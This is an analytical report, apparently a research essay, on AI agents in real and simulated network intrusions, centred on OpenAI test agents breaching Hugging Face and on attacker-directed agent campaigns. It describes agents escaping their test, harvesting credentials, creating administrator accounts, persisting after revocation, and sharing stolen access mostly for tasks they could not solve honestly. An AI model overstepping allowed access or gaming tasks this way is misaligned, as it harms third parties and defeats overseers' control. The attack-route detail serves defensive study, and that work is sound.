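The total includes failed attempts and actions outside Hugging Face. The company rebuilt the record from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as their base, and the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half of the four and a half days. Delinea calculates that the phases in which they moved through internal systems account for 271 actions, or 1.5% of the total. Most of the rest were searches, preparation and failed attempts. Using a stolen administrator's credential may take only one action, so the number of actions is a poor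 measure of how much each method contributed.

The agents may have run code on fewer than 41 machines, because several of the 41 workers can share one machine.

The "136 harvested secrets" were the keys in a single production object, which the agents read on the evening of 11 July, according to the passage of Hugging Face's timeline that Delinea quotes. The agents had already taken other credentials from workers by then. OpenAI reports that the next day they collected more from workers in four cloud regions, including database logins and dozens of keys to outside services. The total number of stolen secrets must therefore have been higher than 136, unless these later credentials were mostly copies of the same ones.

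Delinea counts all 136 as credentials, which may also be wrong. In Kubernetes, the software that manages these clusters, a "key" can simply be the name of a stored entry, and the entry might be a web address or another setting. Still, Hugging Face wrote that everything the agents did afterwards, on that day and the next, followed from this theft. Two of the entries, the network key and the shared administrator credential, opened most of the routes.

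### Did the agents log in or break in?

The agents may not have relied only on logging in. The table shows how they crossed each boundary after reaching the internet.

| Boundary | What got the agents across | Credential or exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Into the outside machine they used as a base | A test application that required no login and could be made to run their commands | Exploit |
| Into the storage account | A login found in public | Credential |
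| Into Hugging Face users' accounts | Tokens found in public | Credential |
| From a user's account to a worker's secrets | A flaw in dataset processing | Exploit |
| From there to running commands on workers | A second flaw in dataset processing | Exploit |
| From a worker to the machine underneath | Workers' tokens and overly broad permissions | Credential |
| Into an internal database | A password from a worker's settings | Credential |
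| Into other clusters | A shared administrator credential | Credential |
| Into the private network and source code | Keys taken from production | Credential |
| Into a user's private file | A token forged with a stolen signing key | Credential |

The agents used credentials to cross seven of the ten boundaries, but the count is misleading because the boundaries were not equally important. The exposed tokens let the agents act as ordinary users. They got from there into the company's own systems only by exploiting flaws in dataset processing, and they obtained every internal credential they used from inside those systems.

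Delinea argues that credentials explain the intrusion, pointing out that the agents never defeated a login check. It divides the intrusion into twelve steps, calling ten "reads" and two the making of new tokens. That count doesn't match its own labels, which mark only four steps as reads. In four others the agents used a credential to gain access, in two they made tokens, in one they ran code, and one was the upload that started the intrusion. The first of the four reads was possible only because of a flaw.

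If Hugging Face had found and fixed both flaws beforehand, the agents would still have had 14 users' tokens, but no known way into production. If the flaws had existed but the workers had held no useful credentials, the agents could have run code on workers and interfered with dataset processing, but they would have needed more exploits to reach the database, the source code or the other clusters. The agents used exploits to break in and then logged in with stolen credentials, much as NCC Group's copy of NotPetya had done.

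Installing available patches would not have stopped the break-in, because the flaws were new and no patches existed for them. It would not have stopped the logins that followed either.

Excessive permissions mattered as much as the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had no rule blocking anyone from starting a process that could control its host machine, and one storage component could start processes anywhere in the cluster. No software update would correct these permissions because they were choices about access, like the administrator rights on Powell's map.

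Stolen credentials were much less useful where Hugging Face had restricted their permissions. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained the credentials of a production machine, but they let it see only that machine and the worker on it. According to Delinea, access rules blocked every attempt to change the company's cloud resources, as well as 84 operations on its stored credentials and cluster keys. Network rules kept the main production database out of reach. The blocked changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agents had marked the destructive requests as trial runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out.

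### Anthropic's four test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the models got in in three of those cases. Claude Opus 4.7 used flaws and perhaps also credentials, Claude Mythos 5 used a credential, and an internal research model used both. In its summary of the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the model used flaws, credentials or both.

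### Many agents, but not a worm

OpenAI's incident involved many agents, whereas each of Anthropic's involved a single Claude instance working alone. METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents had coordinated to do things that none could have done alone. Not all 700 necessarily entered Hugging Face, since some may only have used the message board or downloaded results that others had stolen.

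OpenAI's tests started the agents, whose models kept running on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands to Hugging Face through the outside base. The agents did not copy themselves from one machine to the next. They installed a small control program on the workers to collect instructions and return results. OpenAI doesn't describe this program as containing a model or spreading by itself. The "self-migrating command-and-control" in Hugging Face's first disclosure was the channel for sending instructions, which moved between public services.

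Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from its maker, and asks why OpenAI shouldn't face criminal charges. The comparison is about legal responsibility and would be wrong as a description of how the attack spread. Each copy of the Morris worm attacked further machines from the one it had infected, while OpenAI's agents carried out lateral movement remotely.

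In the epidemic model, every newly infected machine adds another attacker. In this intrusion, taking over another Hugging Face worker gave the agents more access and credentials, but the number of agents depended on how many tests OpenAI was running.

Information did spread between agents. After one agent found the first flaw in dataset processing, agents in separate tests exploited it too. A GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. An agent could therefore start with access that had taken another agent hours to obtain. Agents were especially likely to use the board for tasks they couldn't solve honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

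### How revocation and rebuilding ended it

Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which also uses language models, correctly connected the signs of an attack. But it didn't rate the attack as serious enough to alert the staff on call, which delayed the response. Once staff were involved, they closed the two flaws, removed the agents' control programs, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

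None of these steps would have been enough alone. If Hugging Face had fixed only the flaws, the agents could have kept logging in with the credentials they already had, and they could have stolen replacement credentials through the same flaws if it had only revoked the old ones. Even after both steps, a control program left on a worker could have sent the agents new credentials.

Hugging Face also had to find out what the agents had taken. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would normally take days. The first automated scan of the captured traffic found very few secrets, but the company found about four times as many after decoding the agents' hidden data.

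Delinea reports that Hugging Face replaced every credential its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered, rather than rely on a complete list of the stolen ones. It also rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. It replaced the signing key too, because cancelling the forged tokens one by one would have been useless while the agents could make more.

The last action Hugging Face recovered is from 13 July, six days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. Hugging Face had evidently shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, although some tests may also have finished in the meantime.

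OpenAI learned of its role in the intrusion through credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later an alert about its systems led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. According to Willison, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. The two companies then matched other evidence, including the storage account the agents had used.

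OpenAI's clean-up shows how revoking credentials can fail. On 5 July, before the intrusion, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal service where they kept their message board. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. It resumed the security tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had outside access and a new message board. Revoking the credentials had closed one route, but the agents were still running and could look for another.

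The old credentials also outlasted the agents that stole them. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a signing key and the means to use it among files that earlier agents had left in the same service. They created a new administrator credential for themselves, much as the surviving copy of the Toronto worm used the leaked passwords to start a second outbreak. That day, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own central store, compared with the 136 entries in Hugging Face's production object.

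This time OpenAI revoked the agents' access and also stopped them. It ended the ExploitGym tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 folders that had served as message boards, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers that ran the model, while Hugging Face could only lock the agents out.

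Some of the stolen keys stayed online long after both clean-ups. The agents had hidden data in a huge number of public web links, and the Swarm traces investigators found Hugging Face keys in them in September. Hugging Face didn't know about that list of links until the investigators reported it on 21 September, but it had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked.

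## Attackers who directed AI agents at credentials

OpenAI's agents searched for credentials without anyone suggesting it. In other attacks in 2025 and 2026, people chose the victims and the goal, then left much of the work to AI agents. Those agents also collected and used many stolen logins, but it is harder to tell whether the agents or their operators decided to do so.

### Claude Code and the logins it harvested

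In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded.

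The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a server or checking a login, and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

In Anthropic's example of how an intrusion began, Claude found a flaw, wrote an exploit for it and used it after a person approved. Claude then collected credentials from internal services and settings files, tried them on the systems it had found, and worked out which systems each login opened. Powell had mapped this kind of access from a company's own records, but Claude had to do it from inside by testing logins.

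In another example, Claude logged in to a database with a harvested credential and copied the table of user accounts. Unlike the Morris worm, it then identified the accounts with the most privileges. It also created a new account so the attackers could return, and sorted the stolen data by its value to them.

People intervened at a few points. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to keep. Anthropic says in one passage that they also authorised the use of harvested credentials for lateral movement, but in another that they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Perhaps both are true, and people gave general permission for each victim and decided separately about the most sensitive systems.

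Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. In the two examples, people's share of the working time was even smaller than that suggests, at about 3% to 5%. Claude spent one to four hours on an exploit and people spent 2 to 10 minutes. On a database, Claude spent two to six hours and people spent 5 to 20 minutes. But these percentages don't measure who made the important decisions. A person who takes one minute to approve the use of an administrator's login may affect the outcome more than Claude does in an hour of scanning.

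Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller for credentials than for most other findings, because an agent can test a login by trying it, as OpenAI's agent did with the Hugging Face tokens.

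Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts over the following ten days and notified affected organisations. The bans stopped the group from using Claude through those accounts but didn't cancel the logins Claude had already stolen. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer-term use, so the victims still had to find and revoke the stolen credentials themselves.

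### Searching GitHub for application secrets

The attackers in Anthropic's case used an exploit first and credentials later. A year later, Microsoft described attackers who started with credentials.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that test an organisation's security by attacking it. Attackers used it to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. These are programs that an organisation allows to work with its data, such as a backup service that copies everyone's email. Each application proves its identity with a secret, as a person does with a password. If a programmer leaves that secret in public code, anyone who finds it can act as the application.

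Agents working for the attackers then used the applications to take further actions inside the organisations. The login system had accepted a genuine secret, which Microsoft doesn't treat as a flaw in the system. Installing updates would not have helped. Asking staff for a second proof of identity would not have helped either, because an application logs in without a person.

An application's secret can also work in more places than an employee's password, because many organisations may have approved the same application. The secret can then open whatever data each organisation allows the application to use. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the agents used stolen credentials against such downstream customers. An attacker with an application's secret needs only an Internet connection to reach these customers' data, whereas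 NotPetya needed a network link to get from Nuance to the hospitals.

Two weeks earlier, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described a larger campaign that also used ARTEX. Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-0940 attacked through ConnectWise, a supplier of software for managing other companies' computers, and then misused application credentials across many organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts.

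The number of victims is less clear. *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) reports 2,250 organisations and 2,900 login attempts a minute over four days in October. The headline describes the organisations as "hit", and the summary describes the group as setting out to "breach" them, but some may have received login attempts without being breached. The term "password spray" is also doubtful. It normally means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, whereas Microsoft describes the misuse of application credentials, and Rojas's own account begins with a stolen application credential.

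If the agents had spread their 2,900 attempts a minute evenly across the 2,250 organisations, each would have received slightly more than one a minute. An organisation might not notice that, although Microsoft could see the total. An ordinary script can also send login attempts at this rate, so the rate is little evidence of how much the agents' judgement contributed.

By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that used the framework. The groups were already exploring networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications, and they used the framework to do this faster.

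### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, several news sites reported that AI agents had compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The reports all come from one source, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the attack, which took place between April and June.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a group, probably after money, that broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to scan for credentials and collect them. The group built the system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the hacked organisation's addresses.

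The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the credentials belonged to third parties. The first victim was therefore mainly a base for attacking others, like the outside machine that OpenAI's agents used.

According to CyberInsider, the six hours covered both building the group's system and launching the operation, while the headlines suggest that the theft alone took that long. If the time included building the system, the agents stole the credentials in less than six hours.

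Unlike in the other campaigns, credentials here were what the attackers wanted to steal, and not necessarily how they got in. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* quotes Google's description of a "mass credential harvesting campaign", but Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, called it a "mass exploitation campaign" in a statement to The Hacker News. Both descriptions can be right if the agents used exploits to collect the credentials, in which case patching could have prevented some of the theft.

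### Unit 42's campaigns: exploits first, then logins

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 has published several investigations of this kind. In the broadest, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns against governments, manufacturers, schools and other organisations.

*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises findings on more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, all of which began with a vulnerable web application. The attackers used the application to plant a web shell, a small program that let them send commands to the server. They then gave an agent a goal, such as getting into the payment system, and the agent explored the network, harvested credentials, gained further rights and moved to other machines.

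In one campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server. Within two minutes it began installing web shells there, and over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 places. In another, an agent on a US hospitality and gaming company's cloud server tried to get the credentials the server used for other cloud services. A security setting blocked its first method, but a second worked. The agent then explored 20 services in eight regions and went directly to payment and financial data.

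The agents also used exploits after getting in. One agent worked through five ways of gaining administrator rights and wrote attack code on the victim's machine when ready-made programs failed. It relied on known flaws, which the victim could have patched.

The typical gap between commands was 1.4 seconds when an agent was in control and 23.9 seconds when a person was, but the attacks didn't necessarily progress 17 times faster. In one case, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes spread over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days.

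Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that relied much more on credentials. The attacker got in through an interface open to the Internet. Agents then searched the company's code for tokens and passwords, and the attacker used the tokens to enter the system that stored the company's most powerful credentials. From there the attacker gained full administrator rights, then took keys to the company's cloud services from its software build system.

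The intrusion took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that a human team would have needed about two weeks. It involved no zero-days, which are flaws without a patch. The attacker also used the stolen cloud keys to run AI models at the victim's expense, which the company could stop by revoking the keys. The Toronto worm could instead get computing power by taking over machines with suitable processors.

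One protection that worked was a set of rules restricting changes to the main code, which stopped the agents from hiding backdoors in the files that set up the company's cloud systems. As at Hugging Face, the stolen credentials did not help where the owner had limited what they allowed.

Unit 42 reports that the attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, likewise called the attack a human-directed intrusion in which AI did the work delegated to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*.

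People ran the 25 operations in a further Unit 42 investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), although Unit 42's own *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes autonomous break-ins with Cairn, another framework for AI agents. The operations targeted at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and the attackers gained access or retrieved data at ten of them.

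### Told to use credentials, or choosing them

An agent's use of credentials is directed if a person tells it, directly or through written instructions, to find or use them. It is chosen if the agent has only a goal and uses a credential even though it could reach the goal another way. Most of the credential use in these campaigns was at least partly directed.

| Campaign | How the attackers first got in | What people decided | What they left to the agents |
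|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | An exploit, in Anthropic's example | The targets, and when Claude could collect and use logins | Which logins to try on which systems |
| Search for application secrets | Secrets left in code on GitHub | To look for those secrets | At least some of the work after logging in |
| Six-hour credential theft | A break-in to an organisation's cloud | To collect credentials, with written instructions for doing so | Fixing errors and changing addresses |
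| Ten-hour ransomware attack | An interface open to the Internet | The objectives and the important decisions | Individual steps, such as searching code for passwords |
| Web shell campaigns | Flaws in web applications | The goal, such as the payment system | How to gain rights and reach other machines |

The six-hour campaign is the clearest example of directed use, because its purpose was to collect credentials. It shows that agents can collect them quickly, but not that they would have done so if the attackers had asked for something else. The same is true of the search for application secrets.

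In the espionage campaign, Claude decided which login to try where, but the attackers' software had already set up login checking and lateral movement as separate tasks. People also approved the use of credentials, so the record of the campaign partly reflects what they were willing to allow.

The web shell campaigns come closest to showing agents choosing to seek credentials on their own. An agent told to reach the payment system still has to decide how, and several of these agents looked for credentials. But they started on servers that people had already broken into, where credentials for other systems are often easy to find, and they used exploits when they needed more privileges. Their behavior is at least as consistent with using whatever was available as with preferring credentials.

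In another campaign, Unit 42 found a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to look for systems with known flaws, get tools for exploiting them and start attacks without further approval. The campaign relied on seven vulnerabilities, and its confirmed successes came from exploits the attacker carried out by hand. The attacker had set the model up to look for exploits, so the campaign doesn't show that the model prefers them.

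Investigators can't tell whether an agent prefers credentials without its full instructions and a record of the other routes it could have taken, and they rarely have either. OpenAI's agents are better evidence that agents choose credentials on their own, because nobody had told them to use other people's tokens, though they also needed exploits.

### Which attacks come to light

These attacks were all detected, so agents that were easy to detect are probably overrepresented. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Unit 42 learned about the DeepSeek campaign because the agent accidentally started a file server that exposed its own folder. This let the researchers read the attacker's instructions to the models. A more careful attacker with the same tools might not have exposed those instructions.

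The agents in the web shell campaigns left recognisable traces too. In every campaign, they put headings in their commands and wrote unusually detailed comments, and in more than half they left notes explaining their reasoning. An agent that logged in with a valid password, ran a few ordinary commands and left no notes could easily pass for an employee, so such attacks may be more common than these cases suggest.

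The attacks a company reports also depend on what it can observe. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models. Microsoft runs the login system for Microsoft 365, so it is well placed to notice stolen application secrets. Investigators who look for web shells will mostly find attacks that began with a vulnerable server. Some attackers avoid AI companies' monitoring. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects one China-linked group of running a freely available model on cloud systems the group had broken into.

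In the ransomware case, some of the evidence for AI use came from the attacker, who told Unit 42 about it during negotiations. Unit 42 also found independent signs, including scripts that a model had very probably written and files used to pass information between agents, so the claim that AI was used is credible. The attacker's account of how much the agents did deserves less trust, because an extortionist has a reason to sound formidable.

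Most of the companies reporting these attacks also sell protection against them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents its findings alongside a defence product built on Google's own AI model, and Unit 42's account of the ransomware attack ends by recommending a Palo Alto Networks service. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) is a sponsored article by an employee of GitGuardian, which sells tools for dealing with leaked secrets. The article recommends replacing leaked secrets automatically.

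Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also reports that attackers use ARTEX, and Google competes with Microsoft, so the companies are unlikely to have invented the attacks. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases they publish and how much of the work they attribute to the agents. Words such as "autonomous" attract attention, even when a person chose the victim, broke in and told the agent what to steal.

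## Would reasoning agents rely on credentials more than scripted worms did?

NotPetya's developers decided in advance that it would steal logins and how it would use them. A reasoning agent makes those choices during the attack. The cases from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether an agent would usually choose credentials, because people directed much of the work. The question is also ambiguous, because relying on credentials "more" could mean using them more often in total, using them for a larger share of moves between machines, or getting into more machines with each credential found.

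The invented numbers below show how the answers can differ.

| | Scripted worm | Reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machines entered with an exploit | 10 | 60 |
| Machines entered with a credential | 30 | 60 |
| Credentials' share of all entries | 75% | 50% |
| Credentials found | 20 | 30 |
| Machines entered per credential found | 1.5 | 2 |

This agent uses credentials twice as often as the worm and gains more from each one. But exploits account for half of its moves, compared with a quarter of the worm's, so in that sense it relies on credentials less.

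### Why agents might favour credentials

A scripted worm finds only the kinds of credentials its author described. Many passwords are in places no author thought of and have no fixed form. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague in a chat that the password for the test servers is the old office's street name and the year it closed. A search for strings that look like passwords would miss this, but a language model could interpret the message. Powell built his map from login and access records, so it didn't include such passwords either. In the same network, an agent might be able to reach more machines than a worm that only reads logins from memory.

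Little field evidence exists on this question yet. The nearest example is QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer described in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*. It arrived through a compromised npm package, checked whether the machine had AI tools installed, and used a ready-made prompt to make them search for configuration files. It then tried to collect GitHub and npm tokens. The prompt was the same on every machine, and an ordinary script can find those tokens too, so the AI tools may have added little.

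An agent can also work out where a login is useful. A settings file often names the database a password opens, and an agent can read the name, find the right program and connect. Olympic Destroyer collected passwords from browsers but could try them only through Windows administration tools. An agent could see that one of those passwords belonged to an outside payroll service and log in there. A scripted worm could do that only if its author had written code for each service in advance. The ability to work out where a login is useful would matter most for spread between organisations, where stolen Windows logins rarely work.

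Logging in can also attract less attention than an exploit, and an agent could imitate the account's owner. It could read old login records, see that an administrator usually works on three servers in the morning, and do the same. So far, models seem to be improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

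Agents can keep trying after a failure, and a password that opens none of the machines they can reach now may open one they reach later. Trying again is also cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one very long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also made the least progress.

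Agents may even benefit from somebody else's attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress another model had already made. If owners don't fully clean up after an intrusion, the next agent could find stolen logins already collected.

Credentials may also stay useful longer than exploits. Software companies can use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and one patch protects every machine that installs it, but no patch can fix a password left in a chat. Defenders can also use AI to look for careless access. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of the institute's own research platform for setup mistakes, and fixed several real ones.

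### Why agents might favour exploits

The best counterargument is that an AI agent able to write new exploits could attack any reachable machine with a flaw it can use. Code Red had only one exploit, so it ran out of machines as owners patched that flaw.

Suppose a company installs each patch on 97% of its machines, and the 3% left unpatched are chosen at random each time. The table shows how many machines have at least one of the flaws an attacker can exploit.

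| Exploits the attacker has | Machines with at least one of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |

With 50 exploits, the attacker could get into most of the company's machines without a password. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same neglected machines tend to miss many patches. If the same 3% missed all of them, the figure would stay at 3%. Zero-days would raise the figure, though, because each one exposes every reachable machine that runs the affected software, however carefully the company patches.

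Models are quickly getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of its individual challenges in this area, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working exploits, and found two zero-days in the process. On flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra's best success rate was nearly 40%, compared with about 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it processed only about half as much text.

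These scores may exaggerate the gap between the two skills, because testers focus on exploits. For example, OpenAI treats a model's cyber capability as critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. A model can also reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets, which could include stealing logins. But a working exploit is easier to score than a model's ability to recognise a password in an email, so progress on credentials could be going unnoticed.

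Attacks that use stolen credentials also depend on luck, as the Toronto worm's attempts showed. The owner may cancel a login before the agent uses it, or may have planted it as a decoy. An agent that already has a reliable exploit has less reason to take that risk.

Finally, scripts already handled the easy cases of using stolen logins. By Banks's account, NotPetya took over Maersk within seven minutes of stealing a domain administrator's login, and better reasoning would hardly have improved on that. But writing an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw used to take an expert. If AI helps most with work that scripts couldn't do, it may improve exploits more than the use of stolen logins, and agents would then use credentials for a smaller share of their moves than scripted worms did.

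### What AISI's simulated networks required

AISI has tested how far agents can get when an attack needs both skills. One of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack that includes exploits, credential theft and lateral movement. A model must therefore steal and use credentials to finish it. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. But AISI had built the route in advance, so these results don't show whether the models would have chosen credentials if another route had been available.

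GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't say whether models stall because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they can't sustain a long plan.

AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so the model has to choose its own, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.

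Zero Energy's design should make credential chaining difficult. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it has separate Windows directories for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, and administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts. The models began with no login to any of these directories. Their goal was to steal the NTLM credential of the research directory's built-in administrator.

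GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is presumably the time of a fast run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, so half of them must have taken about 15 hours or more.

Zorz reports that the models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. The models were after a credential, and they probably used technical attacks to get one rather than searching for forgotten passwords.

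The network also had unusually few forgotten passwords for them to find. It had no real users to mention passwords in chats or log in to the wrong computer, and none of the old systems that build up in a real company. An agent in a real network might well use stolen logins more.

Other features of the simulation made the attack easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard because it didn't work well there, so any logins in memory had less protection. The machines lacked recent patches, and nobody was there to respond to an alarm or cancel a stolen login. A mistake in the router's settings also let the model reach internal services and domain controllers without first taking over the machines at the edge of the network. It therefore skipped a stage that might have required both an exploit and a login.

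These weaknesses may explain why Irregular's findings seem to conflict with AISI's. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls its network hardened, but a company with Credential Guard, current patches and people watching for intruders would be harder to attack.

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, found that a model's success also depends on the software around it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack into seven stages, including obtaining credentials and moving to other machines. The attack usually ends with control of the domain. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the attack at first, but that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. Attackers may therefore not need the best model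 to combine exploits with stolen logins.

### Incalmo and the 48 databases

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Incalmo*. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. In the best earlier system they tested, a language model wrote each command. In Incalmo, the model only chooses among five tasks, which ordinary programs then carry out. The tasks are scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining further rights and copying data out.

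When both systems used Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one important machine or dataset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the earlier system did so in three. This measure is generous because it required only one success in five attempts. Incalmo reached every target in only nine networks.

One network was a 50-machine replica of the part of the credit agency Equifax's network that attackers broke into in 2017, and 48 of its machines were databases. Incalmo found two web servers with a known flaw and used an exploit to enter one, but that server gave it no way further into the network. It then entered the other the same way and found logins stored as plain text. The model chose to use them on all the databases, and Incalmo copied the data from all 48 within 54 minutes. The real attackers had followed much the same route.

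The model was only partly responsible for stealing the logins. It decided to search the server and chose where to use the logins found there, but a fixed program did the searching, by looking in common folders. When Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five tasks itself, it failed in all three networks they tried. They then let it take over one task at a time and listed four at which it was promising. The list did not include searching for information, which covers finding credentials. This is only weak evidence that models are bad at recognising credentials, since the model dates from 2024 and had just ten steps for each task.

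The earlier system's failures suggest that models in 2025 were better at using logins they found to move between machines than at exploiting software flaws. Depending on the model, between 47% and 90% of the system's tasks in two of the networks were irrelevant to any working attack, and it often got exploits wrong. In the first ten networks, it had some success only in the copy of Equifax's network and in one where each machine held a login for another. Its wasted efforts included guessing passwords, so it needed logins it could find. Models have since become much better at exploits, which may have weakened this reason to use credentials.

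Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, a tool that runs attacks without a language model. It has more than 1,000 actions, but it reached none of the targets in the same ten networks and often attacked the computer it was running on. Having so many actions was evidently not enough without a sensible way to choose among them. In Incalmo, even small models could choose fairly well. The three networks where Incalmo failed all required a second scan from inside, and the model didn't seem to account for the fact that machines invisible from outside might be visible from there. An agent with this weakness could have the right password for a machine but never find that machine.

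These results don't measure how often an agent would prefer credentials. In the 30 networks they generated by computer, Singer and colleagues randomly gave each link between machines either a software flaw or a setup mistake, such as a plain-text login. Those random choices largely determined how often an agent needed a login. The networks also had no defenders, and Incalmo used only known flaws.

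### How real intrusions begin

Figures from real intrusions don't rely on invented networks, but they mostly describe human attackers. Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, exploits started 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while credential abuse fell to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Security Point Break (2026) attributes part of this fall to Verizon now counting pretexting, in which attackers deceive people with a made-up story, as a separate category.

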